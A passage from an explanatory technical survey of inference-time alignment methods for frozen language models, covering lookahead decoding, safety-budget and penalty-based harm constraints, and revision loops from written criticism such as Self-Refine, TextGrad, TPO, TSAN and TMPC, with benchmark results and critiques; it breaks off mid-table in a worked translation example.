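The sampling procedure differs slightly from this formula. It weights every rollout separately, so it averages the exponentials instead of taking the exponential of the average. Suppose each return is either 0 or 1, with the same means as before. The breakfast opening then benefits from the one rollout in five that turns out well, and the museum's share is 56 per cent. The sampling procedure is closer than the formula to the exact rule for steering by reward, which also averages exponentials over possible futures. The main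 difference is that Predictive-Decoding stops each future after $T_0$ steps.

The default score, a rollout's probability under the frozen model, is a bigger problem for alignment. A high probability is some evidence that arithmetic is correct, but weak evidence that a reader would prefer the text. The probability also shrinks with length. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.00003, and at ordinary temperatures the exponentials of such small numbers are nearly equal. A version for prose would need a reward model, or at least a score averaged over tokens.

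### How short-sighted the model was

Ma and colleagues also measured how often a model's step-by-step choices miss a more probable complete answer. They define the *myopic gap* as

$$p^* = \max_{a_0,\dots,a_T} P(a_0,\dots,a_T) - P(a'_0,\dots,a'_T),$$

where $a'_0,\dots,a'_T$ is the answer that results from taking the most probable option at every point. A gap above 0.01 counts as myopic. Nobody can search all answers for the true maximum, so they used the outputs of Predictive-Decoding and of beam search, which keeps several high-probability continuations at once. The real gap may therefore be larger than the measured one.

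By this measure, Llama-3-8B was myopic on 62.8 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, and 59.1 per cent of those in MATH, a harder set. On GSM8K it answered 65 per cent of the myopic cases correctly and 82 per cent of the others. This gap doesn't show that myopia caused the errors, because difficult problems may both spread the model's probability over more answers and lead to more mistakes. More than half of the correct GSM8K answers were also myopic, so missing the most probable answer often did no harm.

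They then looked at how well models judge their own unfinished work. In the 2025 conference version of the paper, Ma, Zhao and colleagues give an example from AlfWorld, a text game of household tasks, in which the player has to examine an alarm clock with a desk lamp. The model goes to a side table, picks up a mobile phone, and walks to another table, giving the two wrong moves probabilities of 0.89 and 0.91. The probability falls to 0.45 only when the model tries to pick up the alarm clock and can't, presumably because it is still holding the phone.

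Foresight improved this kind of judgement in one test and had mixed results in another. On AlfWorld, three steps of foresight raised the correlation between GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and human ratings from 0.13 to 0.29. On GSM8K, the same amount of foresight slightly reduced the calibration error of Llama-3-8B's scores, from 0.332 to 0.323, but the correlation with human labels fell from 0.42 to 0.38. Foresight had lowered the scores of some correct steps as well as those of mistakes.

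In AlfWorld the rollouts also contained invented facts, such as an apple in a fridge that had none. When Ma and colleagues replaced the imagined results of each action with the game's real responses, the correlation rose to 0.52. The same problem arises in planning a conversation, where the rollouts have to predict the user's replies, but not in planning an essay, where they don't have to predict the outside world.

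All these measurements come from reasoning and game-playing tasks and from models released in 2024 or earlier. Developers have since trained models to reason at length and correct themselves before answering, so the percentages may be quite different for current models.

### Whether the gains justify the computation

Predictive-Decoding raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 71.3 to 78.5 per cent on GSM8K and from 29.7 to 34.0 per cent on MATH, using about 21 times the computation. Self-consistency, a much simpler method, generates eight independent solutions and takes the most common answer. It reached 80.9 per cent on GSM8K, the easier of the two sets, with about a third of Predictive-Decoding's computation, but only 31.8 per cent on MATH.

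Lookahead compared more favourably with ranking when both used a reward model trained to check mathematical steps. Ranking eight complete solutions scored 85.9 per cent on GSM8K, while Predictive-Decoding scored 87.9 per cent with four times the computation and 89.9 per cent with eight times. Ma and colleagues found that simple ranking levelled off as they generated more solutions, so it may not have matched these scores even with the same computation.

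Lookahead is most clearly useful in tasks where the model can't undo its actions. On AlfWorld, Llama-3.1-70B completed 44.0 per cent of tasks with Predictive-Decoding and 19.4 per cent without it, though the computation rose about fiftyfold. Planning is less necessary for generating text, and best-of-N is a strong alternative there, because the model can usually write several complete attempts and choose one, which an agent in the middle of a game can't do.

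Ma and colleagues left free-form writing to future work, and much of the later research has focused on reasoning and code. *φ-Decoding* (2025) keeps the exponential weighting but values a step differently, combining the change in the probability of the simulated future with a score based on clusters of similar futures. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) describes such scores as heuristics and looks for a more principled one. Neither change settles whether a model's confidence in its future text is a useful guide to what readers want.

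### Planning within a safety budget

Safety research offers a way to test the procedure on open-ended replies. A helpful answer may still be unacceptable if it does too much harm, so the procedure has to maximise helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, treat the limit as a budget. Their method, InferenceGuard, has a cost model that gives each piece of text a safety cost of zero or more. The state of the decision process includes the text so far and a number $z_t$ for the budget that remains:

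$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - C_{\text{safety}}(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later costs count for less, but when $\gamma=1$ the update is plain subtraction. If the budget is 10 and three sentences have costs of 3, 4 and 4, the remaining budget is 7, then 3, then −1, and the response has failed. Costs are never negative, so harmless later sentences can't restore an exhausted budget. Adding $z_t$ to the state combines two requirements into one objective. The procedure minimises the ordinary task cost but treats it as infinite once the budget has run out.

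This is where the "almost surely" in the title comes from. If a policy had even a one-in-a-billion chance of exceeding the budget, its expected cost would be infinite. Any policy with a finite expected cost therefore stays within the budget with probability 1. The theorem requires several things:

- Some policy with a finite expected cost has to exist, so the frozen model must be able to write an answer that stays within the budget.
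- The procedure has to follow the optimal policy, not an approximation to it.
- The model's internal state has to contain everything needed to determine future costs.

Even then, the guarantee covers harm only as the cost model measures it. A harmful sentence that scores zero doesn't count.

The program that Ji and colleagues ran is an approximation. They trained a small critic network to predict from the frozen model's internal state whether the finished response will stay within budget and how well it will do the task. The program samples several blocks of text, keeps the best-scoring ones, and continues from those. It gives a block a large penalty unless the critic puts the chance of staying within budget above 50 per cent, which is a much weaker test than the theorem's certainty. If every block fails, the program bans their tokens from the same positions and samples again.

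With the budget set at 10, 91.04 per cent of the responses from Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, stayed within it. So did all the responses from Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. Both models did better with this method than with the rival test-time methods, but the theoretical guarantee didn't hold in practice for Alpaca-7B, which exceeded the budget in about one response in eleven. The evaluation also used a cost model of the same kind as the one that defines the budget. Ji and colleagues don't claim protection against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

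Ji and colleagues tried adding the remaining budget to the token-level methods ARGS and RE-Control, but it didn't help. The budget didn't affect which token was chosen until it ran out, and by then the procedure couldn't recover. A budget therefore needs lookahead, because a forecast of the final total lets the procedure choose a safer continuation before the budget runs out.

### Putting a price on harm

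The common alternative to a budget is a penalty. The procedure scores a response by $r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)$, where $c$ is its safety cost and $\lambda$ sets how much each unit of that cost lowers the score. Suppose one response has a reward of 3 and a safety cost of 2, while another has a reward of 2 and no safety cost. The riskier response scores higher when $\lambda$ is below 0.5. People usually set $\lambda$ by trial and error.

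Lagrangian Reward Augmentation, which Chittepu and colleagues published in July 2026, calculates the price from a limit $d$ on average cost. For each value of $\lambda$ there is an ideal distribution of responses, the frozen model's own distribution reweighted by $\exp((r-\lambda c)/\beta)$. The function $g$ that they minimise to find the best price has the slope

$$g'(\lambda) = d - \mathbb{E}[c],$$

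with the average taken over that ideal distribution. Raising the price never raises the average cost. The right price is therefore the one at which the average cost equals $d$, or zero if the average is within the limit without any penalty.

To find $\lambda$, the program samples several responses to each of a small set of prompts and scores them once for reward and cost. It then searches an interval, such as 0 to 2. If the average cost at $\lambda=1$ is below the limit, it tries 0.5, and if it is above, it tries 1.5, halving the interval each time. Changing $\lambda$ only reweights the samples, so the search doesn't need to generate new text. For Llama-3.2-3B the result was 0.6. Best-of-N answers exceeded the limit at lower values and gave up more helpfulness than the limit required at higher ones.

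Chittepu and colleagues say that the price has its exact meaning for methods that sample whole responses, such as best-of-N. Their theorem is about the ideal reweighted distribution, which best-of-N only approximates, though the experiment suggests that the approximation was good enough. They present the price's use in token-level steering as only a heuristic. The calibration also assumes that users' prompts resemble the calibration prompts.

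The benefit was hard to detect when a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated the best-of-N answers, because its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings barely changed with $\lambda$. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between the judge's two ratings, which was 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models. That is plausible, but changing $\lambda$ may also have mainly affected features that the cost model is sensitive to and GPT-4o-mini is not.

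A limit on the average is much weaker than InferenceGuard's limit on every response. If 99 answers have a safety cost of 5 each and one has a cost of 400, the average is 8.95, which still satisfies an average limit of 10. The earlier penalty-based methods that Ji and colleagues tested against InferenceGuard had reasonable average costs but broke the limit on individual responses, and they were too cautious on prompts whose answers were already safe. Using a single penalty weight for all prompts can cause both problems. Ji and colleagues didn't test the calibrated penalty weight of 2026, but calibration doesn't remove this weakness. A limit on the average may suit mild faults such as rudeness, where occasional lapses are tolerable, but a limit on each response is better suited to dangerous instructions.

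### Horizon, rollouts and scoring errors

Ma and colleagues varied the number of foresight steps for Llama-3-8B. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and computation is measured relative to ordinary generation.

| Steps of foresight | Computation | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6× | 77.0 | 45.1 |
| 2 | 7.2× | 76.4 | 48.8 |
| 4 | 14.4× | 77.9 | 52.4 |
| 6 | 21.5× | 78.5 | 57.3 |

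Without lookahead, the model scored 71.3 on GSM8K and 44.3 on HumanEval. One step of lookahead brought most of the gain in arithmetic, while the programming score kept rising with more steps. But a very short lookahead can also be enough for code. *AdaDec* (2025) extends each of several candidates for the next token and finds that about five tokens of lookahead are enough, because most dependencies in code are local. The difference is probably that *AdaDec* compares single tokens, which takes only enough text to show whether the line makes sense, whereas comparing whole steps of a solution takes enough to show whether the approach works.

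The number of rollouts had a less regular effect. On HumanEval, accuracy was 51.2 per cent with two rollouts, 54.3 with four, 50.6 with six and 57.3 with eight. The benchmark has only 164 problems, so chance alone can move a score by about four points. With eight rollouts per step, reusing old rollouts raised accuracy from 49.4 to 57.3 per cent and took little extra computation. The program can count an earlier rollout again if it began with the steps the program has since chosen, because its remaining steps are still a valid forecast.

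Longer horizons need more rollouts because most of the variation in the final score comes from text the program will discard. Suppose choosing the better of two sentences raises the average final score by 0.2, and the scores of complete rollouts have a standard deviation of 1. The program would need about 200 rollouts from each sentence to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. If the better sentence raised the average by 1, eight from each would be enough. The program should therefore look ahead only as far as it can distinguish the effect of a choice from random variation.

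Compute rises quickly with the number of rollouts and how far ahead they look. Suppose a planner writes a 600-token answer in twelve segments, with eight rollouts per segment, each looking up to three segments ahead. Without reusing text from earlier rollouts, the model generates about 16,800 tokens, the equivalent of 28 complete answers. A fair test would compare this planner with best-of-28.

One way to save computation is to look ahead only at difficult points, as *DeepLook* (2026) does for reasoning. When the model's confidence drops, the program discards the latest segment and starts several branches from the text before it. It extends each branch by a few segments and scores it by the model's average confidence over that extension. *DeepLook* describes this score as a measure of stability, not correctness. A confidently wrong branch would still score well, and a confident mistake on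 the main path wouldn't trigger the search.

More rollouts also make overoptimisation worse. If all the candidates are equally good and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the winner of eight is overrated by about 0.43 on average, and the winner of a hundred by about 0.75. A planner selects this way at every segment, so a bias in the scorer, such as overrating confident phrasing, can affect each one. Sampling by weight, as Predictive-Decoding does, reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. A trained critic avoids the computation that long rollouts require, but it has systematic errors of its own.

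Looking ahead is even harder for long documents. Simulating the next few paragraphs can't show whether an opening suits a conclusion several pages later, and simulating the whole document at every step would take far too much compute. Planning at that scale requires a coarser unit, such as the headings of an outline.

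## Revising a whole response from written criticism

In iterative refinement, the frozen model finishes a response, the procedure checks it for faults, and the model rewrites it. The scorer always has a complete response to judge, so the procedure doesn't have to predict how an unfinished one will turn out. Written criticism can also identify a missing step or a rude tone, which a single number can't.

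### Self-Refine

The basic loop of draft, criticism and rewrite comes from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which uses one model and three prompts:

1. With the first prompt, the model writes a draft $y_0$ for the task $x$.
2. With the second, the same model criticises the draft. This prompt contains worked examples of criticism that point to a particular passage and propose a concrete change.
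3. With the third, the model rewrites the draft in the light of the criticism.

The program repeats steps 2 and 3 up to four times, or until the criticism includes a signal to stop. It puts all the earlier drafts and criticisms into the prompt for each rewrite, so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes:

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, f_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, f_t).$$

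Here $M$ is the model, $f_t$ is its criticism of version $t$, and $\|$ joins pieces of text. In one example, the draft program adds up the numbers from 1 to $N$ one at a time. The criticism is that this is slow and that the formula $N(N+1)/2$ would be better. The rewritten program uses the formula.

Madaan and colleagues tested seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and claimed an average improvement of about 20 percentage points. GPT-4's scores were:

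| Task | One draft | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue response | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Sentiment reversal | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Constrained generation | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Code readability | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Acronym generation | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Code optimisation | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Maths | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The average combines different kinds of score. The constrained generation score, which tripled, measures how many of up to 30 required concepts the model fits into a sentence. The dialogue figures are each side's share of the same comparisons, so they add up to 100, and equally good replies would get 50 each. The 49-point gap means the refined reply won about three in four comparisons.

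A single draft is also a weak baseline for a revision loop, which writes several drafts. In a harder test, people compared one refined answer with four independent ChatGPT drafts and still preferred the refined one.

The criticism itself helped more on some tasks than on others. For sentiment reversal, where the model rewrites a text to express the opposite feeling, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic criticism, and 0 with none. Rewriting without criticism worked fairly well for acronyms and for speeding up code. Across these three tasks, generic criticism gave 44 to 72 per cent of the benefit of specific criticism.

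Maths results hardly improved because the model rarely detected its errors. For 94 per cent of the problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The gain rose above five points when an outside source revealed whether the answer was wrong. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) notes that later work on reasoning and planning also found that self-correction often fails without outside feedback.

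Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 coding and maths cases where the loop failed. The criticism misidentified the error's location in 33 per cent of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61 per cent. The model mishandled good criticism in only 6 per cent. Better information about what is wrong with a draft should therefore help more than better rewriting, at least for models that can already follow instructions.

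### Criticism as a "gradient"

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, turned the loop into a general framework by borrowing the vocabulary of neural-network training. In ordinary training, a loss function measures how badly the network is doing. Its gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights $\theta$ would increase the loss fastest, so the program moves them the opposite way:

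$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. In TextGrad, the loss is a written evaluation, the gradient is a set of written suggestions, and the update is a rewrite that follows them.

The same prompts can improve either a single answer or a prompt meant for many questions. To improve a prompt, the model first criticises the resulting answer, then uses that criticism to work out what to change in the prompt. On a set of difficult programming problems, GPT-4o solved 23 per cent in one attempt, 31 per cent with an earlier refinement method, and 36 per cent with TextGrad. The TextGrad loop also used results from running the code on a few tests, which are far more reliable than a model's judgement of its own writing.

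### One round of TPO

For open-ended answers there are no tests to run, so test-time preference optimisation, or TPO, uses a reward model instead. Li and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. It works like this:

1. The frozen model writes $N$ responses to a query $x$. The reward model scores them, and the program stores the responses and scores in a cache.
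2. The program takes the highest-scoring response $v$ and the lowest-scoring response $\hat v$ from the cache.
3. The model compares the two and explains why one was better. This explanation is the *textual loss*.
4. The model turns the explanation into suggestions for improving $v$. These are the *textual gradient*.
5. The model writes $N$ new versions of $v$ that follow the suggestions. The reward model scores them, and the program adds them to the cache.

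Steps 2 to 5 make one round. After $D$ rounds the program returns the highest-scoring response in the cache, whichever round it came from. In symbols, the three writing steps are

$$\mathcal{L} = M(P_{\text{loss}}(x,v,\hat v)), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} = M(P_{\text{grad}}(\mathcal{L})), \qquad v_{\text{new}}^{(1)},\dots,v_{\text{new}}^{(N)} \sim M\Big(P_{\text{update}}\Big(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v}\Big)\Big),$$

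where each $P$ is a prompt. Li and colleagues wrote the first prompt themselves and took the other two from TextGrad.

The first prompt contains the query and the two responses, labelled as chosen and rejected, but not their scores. The frozen model therefore receives only the reward model's ranking and has to infer the reasons for it. If the reward model scored a response higher for its length or headings, the frozen model could attribute the ranking to clarity and then revise for clarity.

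### Finding water in the desert

One worked example in the paper starts from the query "How do you get water in the desert?" The highest-scoring first response describes wells, rainwater, natural springs, desalination and fog nets in about 250 words. The lowest-scoring one is a single 28-word sentence that suggests digging a hole and waiting for water to collect in it, or gathering morning dew.

In the textual loss, the model praises the longer answer for its range and detail and calls the shorter one oversimplified. In the textual gradient, it suggests adding real examples, the limitations of each method, practical tips such as water-efficient appliances, and references.

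The new response keeps the draft almost word for word and adds an example to each method, such as the wells of the Bedouin and fog harvesting in the Atacama Desert. It ends with a new paragraph on saving water, which also mentions appliances. It has about 425 words and no references, and it mentions no limitations beyond those in the draft. Someone writing a school report might well prefer it to the draft, but a stranded traveller probably wouldn't. It leaves out the idea of gathering dew, which might have helped the traveller.

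The loop doesn't check facts either. Another example is about the BBC's 1957 April Fools' Day broadcast on a Swiss spaghetti harvest. The model suggests adding a quotation to make the answer more engaging, and the new version has a viewer asking whether to put a sprig of spaghetti in a tin of tomato sauce. As the story is usually told, the BBC gave that advice to viewers who rang up. The new version also mentions people ringing the BBC to ask how to grow a spaghetti tree, a detail found only in the rejected response. Rewriting can therefore combine good material from several responses, which best-of-N can't do.

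### Why nothing guarantees descent

When a loss function is smooth, a small enough step against a nonzero gradient always reduces it. Revising text from written criticism has no such guarantee, because a suggestion can't be made "small enough" and the model may misjudge the reason for a score or follow its own advice badly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the textual gradient a metaphor.

TPO does have a weaker guarantee. The highest score in its cache can't fall from one round to the next, because the program never discards a response. This would be true even if the suggestions were nonsense, and it is also true of best-of-N as $N$ grows. A rising top score therefore doesn't show that the criticism has any effect.

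Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether written feedback works like a gradient. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to improve prompts for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic, and in some runs they replaced the correct answers in the evaluation with incorrect ones. If the feedback worked like a gradient, the incorrect answers should have made the prompts worse. They found no significant fall in accuracy on any of the three sets.

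Their explanation is that the feedback mostly produces general advice, such as to reason step by step or to avoid concluding that the answer is unknown. General advice may matter more for prompts, which have to work for many questions, than for revising one answer. The test could also reliably detect only large effects. But the suggestions in the desert example are just as general, since nearly any answer could have more examples, limitations, tips and references. A useful test of TPO would swap the labels, so that the model has to explain why the worse response is better, and measure how much of the gain remains.

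*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) compares a new version with the best one so far and replaces the old version only if the new one wins. It records the judge's reasons each time and includes all of them in the next prompt. Lee, Boen and Finn accept that textual feedback doesn't guarantee convergence, but argue that it still indicates how to improve the text. They show that, under idealised assumptions, the number of steps needed doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, whereas a search that uses only scores becomes exponentially slower as dimensions are added.

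If criticism identifies what to change, the model doesn't have to try changes at random. This is relevant to the "curse of dimensionality", the objection that there are too many possible responses to search. Lee and colleagues offer the proof as motivation, because its assumptions don't strictly hold for text. Their experiments covered drawings, prompts and molecules, all of which are easier to judge than essays.

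Feedback also becomes harder to use when it passes through a long chain of model calls. In one test of TextGrad, *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (2026) found that messages grew from 3,000 tokens to over 40,000 as the chain deepened from one level to five. Summarising the messages kept them short but removed the specific advice. TPO largely avoids this problem because it criticises the response directly and writes a new critique in each round.

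### Results with two rounds of five samples

Li and colleagues mainly tested TPO with $N=5$ and $D=2$, so each query required fifteen responses, two comparisons and two sets of suggestions. They stopped at two rounds because the first brought the largest improvement and later ones added less.

The model of most interest is Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, which its developers trained on example answers but not on preferences. The comparison models are Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has had extensive preference training, and a version of the SFT model that Li and colleagues trained with DPO. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are sets of open-ended requests on which an AI judge compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. The length-controlled rate statistically corrects for judges' preference for longer answers. MATH-500 consists of maths problems with known answers.

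| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 27.8 | 16.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| SFT with TPO | 33.0 | 40.5 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| SFT with TPO, five rounds of 20 | 37.8 | 55.7 | 77.5 | 71.8 |
| DPO | 32.3 | 23.1 | 50.4 | 63.4 |
| Instruct | 36.9 | 34.9 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| Instruct with TPO | 39.1 | 48.5 | 69.5 | 71.6 |

TPO raised the SFT model's Arena-Hard score from well below the Instruct model's to well above it. The score was 70.5 with a second reward model, so the result doesn't depend on one particular reward model. The smaller Mistral-Small-Instruct-2409, which has 22 billion parameters, improved from 53.8 to 72.2.

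The DPO model learned from the same reward model that guided TPO, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of training preferences into the weights against applying them at test time. TPO scored higher than the DPO model on every benchmark. But the DPO model answered each query once, while TPO chose from fifteen responses, so some of the difference comes from selection.

To test what revision adds to selection, Li and colleagues compared TPO with best-of-N sampling on 300 prompts, with GPT-4 as judge. TPO generated fifteen responses per prompt and won 65.2 per cent of comparisons with best-of-30 and 57.5 per cent with best-of-60. With 300 comparisons, the standard error is about three points, so even the smaller lead is probably real. This is the best evidence that revising from written criticism produces answers that plain sampling rarely would.

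They also tested a simpler loop, called *revision*, in which the model discusses the strengths and weaknesses of the best response in the cache without seeing a rejected one. On the SFT model, both loops raised the average reward in each round, and TPO scored higher from the second round on. On models that already had preference training, revision added little while TPO still helped. A bad example therefore seems to be useful, perhaps because an answer that is already good gives the model too little to criticise. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with best-of-N, because the scores came from the same reward model that TPO optimises for.

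### How much of the gain is length

TPO raised the SFT model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval by 23.7 points, but its length-controlled win rate by only 5.2. Before TPO, the raw rate was well below the length-controlled rate, which suggests that the model's answers were shorter than the reference answers. After TPO, the raw rate was above the length-controlled rate, so most of the raw gain probably comes from longer answers. The Instruct model shows the same pattern, with gains of 13.6 and 2.2 points.

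The comparison step may encourage longer responses. In the desert example, the chosen response was nine times as long as the rejected one, and the obvious explanation for the choice was that it was "more comprehensive". A model that treats this explanation as advice will write more.

Longer answers can be better, so correcting for length may also remove credit for useful detail. The nine-point rise on MATH-500 can't come from a judge's preference for long answers, because the final answer is either right or wrong. But the Arena-Hard scores and the comparisons with best-of-N are raw win rates, so they may overstate the improvement as much as the raw AlpacaEval score does. An improvement of 5 points is more credible than one of 24, and it puts the SFT model slightly below the Instruct model rather than above it.

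### Width against depth

A TPO user can spend extra computation on width, meaning more responses per round, or on depth, meaning more rounds. Li and colleagues found that raising $N$ from 5 to 20 helped before levelling off, and that additional rounds could make up for a smaller width. Three settings reached similar reward scores:

| Responses per round | Rounds of revision | Responses in total |
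|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 45 |
| 10 | 3 | 40 |
| 5 | 4 | 25 |

Adding rounds was more efficient here than adding responses to each round, since later responses build on the best earlier ones. It is also slower, because a computer can generate the responses within a round at the same time but has to run the rounds in order.

Results on reasoning problems conflict over whether repeated revision works better than sampling independent solutions. On the 30 competition questions of AIME 2025, *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that taking the most common answer from independent solutions beat repeated revision. Telling the model only "Please re-answer" also worked better than having it look for problems in its last solution. But *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that repeated revision did better for several openly available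 models when both methods used the same amount of computation.

Combining several attempts may work better than extending a single one. *SPIRAL* (2026) found that longer sequential reasoning can stop helping, while voting and recursive self-aggregation kept improving with more compute. In recursive self-aggregation, the model repeatedly merges several solutions into new ones. This also did better than voting.

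These results carry over only partly to open-ended writing. Majority voting works in maths because different solutions can reach the same final answer. Essays have no such answer to count, so a scorer has to choose between them or the model has to merge them. The maths loops also left the model to find its own errors, while TPO at least gives it a ranking from outside.

### Models that can't use the criticism

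When Li and colleagues ran TPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average reward of its responses fell over successive rounds. They concluded that TPO depends on a model's ability to follow instructions, since the model has to explain a preference, turn the explanation into suggestions, and carry them out. Madaan and colleagues had seen a similar failure with Vicuna-13B, which often repeated its draft or invented a conversation instead of revising, even when they supplied the criticism themselves.

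The falling curve shows the average of each round's new responses. TPO returns the best response in the cache, so its score can't be lower than that of the best first draft. For a weak model, then, the loop's main drawback is wasted computation. Self-Refine returns the last version, which can be worse than the first draft.

Criticising and rewriting may need different amounts of skill. *PrefPO* (2026) improves prompts by using one model to compare two versions and another to write the next, and the rewriting model's ability mattered more. In Self-Refine, by contrast, most failures came from bad criticism, usually because it proposed the wrong fix. PrefPO may leave the rewriting model to work out most of the fix, which would help explain the difference.

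Li and colleagues suggest that small models could benefit from TPO if developers trained them for its steps. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) takes a related approach and trains a model to predict an outside judge's criticism. The model can then criticise and revise its own answers without the judge. This training changes the model's weights, so it prepares a model for test-time refinement rather than improving a frozen one.

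### A successor and a partial replication

TPO uses the best and worst responses but revises only the best. Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Self-Attention Network*, argue that this wastes good material in the others, since one response may be accurate and another clear. Their method, TSAN, puts the four highest-scoring responses into one prompt. The model analyses the strengths of each and combines them in a new response, which then goes through a round of criticism and rewriting. The method is named after attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens, though it only loosely resembles it.

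Mo and colleagues also ran TPO for comparison. Their results for five rounds include:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard 2 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, compressed | 3.0 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 22.0 |
| with TPO | 18.3 | 22.2 | 6.0 | 32.0 |
| with TSAN | 18.6 | 17.1 | 8.5 | 28.2 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 61.6 | 70.3 | 72.5 | 96.0 |
| with TPO | 63.9 | 72.7 | 75.2 | 95.0 |
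| with TSAN | 67.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 97.6 |
| Qwen-3-Plus | 65.1 | 68.4 | 47.3 | 90.0 |
| with TSAN | 57.6 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 90.8 |

TPO greatly improved the Llama model's results on AlpacaEval and in maths, but barely changed them on Arena-Hard 2, a harder version of the earlier benchmark. The length-controlled win rate rose nearly as much as the raw win rate, so longer answers don't explain the improvement in this run. However, Mo and colleagues used a copy of the model compressed to four bits per weight, which solved 22 per cent of the maths problems, compared with 61.8 per cent in the original tests. Such compression rarely lowers accuracy that much, so other settings probably differed too, and the run is only a rough replication.

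The results for gpt-oss-20B, a newer reasoning model from OpenAI, are more informative about current systems. TPO raised its win rates by two or three points and lowered its maths score by one. Its average reward on HH-RLHF also fell, from 1.63 to 1.44, which is strange for a method that returns the highest-scoring response it has found. If the same reward model both selected the responses and measured the average reward, the runs with and without TPO can't have been quite comparable.

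TSAN did better than TPO on gpt-oss-20B in every test. It also raised the average reward of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on which TPO had failed. Mo and colleagues think that small models find it easier to compare and merge concrete answers than to act on abstract criticism. That is plausible, though their only evidence for the Llama model is a rising reward score.

TSAN raised Qwen-3-Plus's raw AlpacaEval win rate by 3.3 points but lowered its length-controlled win rate by 7.5. Merging four good answers can easily produce a long one, and the extra text seems to have helped this model only with judges who favour length.

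Both methods rewrite the entire response in every round. In a long text, a rewrite may improve one paragraph and make another worse, and a single score for the whole text won't show that both happened.

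## Combining planning with revision: Textual Model Predictive Control

Textual Model Predictive Control, or TMPC, scores the parts of a draft separately so that a rewrite can keep the good ones. The frozen model writes a complete response, and a program cuts it into segments and saves the high-scoring ones. The model then writes a new complete response with the saved segments in its prompt. Wang, Chen and colleagues first released the method in *Plan2Align* (2025), for translating long passages. They later extended it to open-ended answers and code, and presented it under its new name at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

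Wang and colleagues designed TMPC for small models. TPO has the model explain why one answer beat another and then work out what to change, which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did poorly. TMPC instead gives the model pieces of text, already in order, and has it use them to write a better complete text. They argue that this is easier because the model doesn't have to decide where each piece belongs.

### How the algorithm works

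1. The frozen model writes a first response to the prompt.
2. The program cuts the response into segments and obtains a score for each one.
3. It stores every segment that scores above a threshold $\alpha$ in the *subgoal buffer*.
4. The frozen model writes $K$ complete new responses, with segments from the buffer in its prompt.
5. The program cuts and scores these too, and adds the good segments to the buffer. Once the buffer is full, better segments replace worse ones.
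6. After $T$ rounds of steps 4 and 5, the program returns the complete response with the highest score, whichever round it came from.

If $A$ is the set of segments in the new responses and the buffer $\mathcal{B}$ has room for $k$ of them, the update in step 5 amounts to

$$\mathcal{B} \leftarrow \text{top-}k\big(\mathcal{B} \cup \{a \in A : R(a) > \alpha\}\big).$$

The term "subgoal" comes from hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent divides a long task into stages. Wang and colleagues call their version *hindsight subgoal identification* because the program chooses the stages from text the model has already written. They call step 4 *subgoal-conditioned re-generation*.

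The settings differ by task:

| | Translation | Long responses | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | Three sentences | A third of the response | The whole program |
| Scorer | Reward model | Reward model | Unit tests |
| Threshold | 1 | 4 | At least one test passed |
| Rounds | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| New responses per round | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With this algorithm, the model writes $1+TK$ complete responses, ten for a translation or a long answer and sixteen for a program. The responses within a round vary because the model is given different instructions. For long answers, it is asked for a concise and clear version, a detailed and informative one, and a balanced and well-structured one. For translations, it is asked for a literal, a precise or an imaginative rendering.

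### A three-sentence example

Wang and colleagues work through three lines of Chinese fiction. The first is a call to live earnestly. In the second, Lü Shu is not a fool who overrates himself, so he must be confident of getting away unharmed since he chose to come along. In the third, the foot joins with the ground, the leg with the waist, the waist with the arm, and the arm with force.

The model's first draft has seven English sentences. The program matches them to the three Chinese ones and scores each group:

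| Line | First draft | Above threshold? | Next version |
|---|---|---|---|
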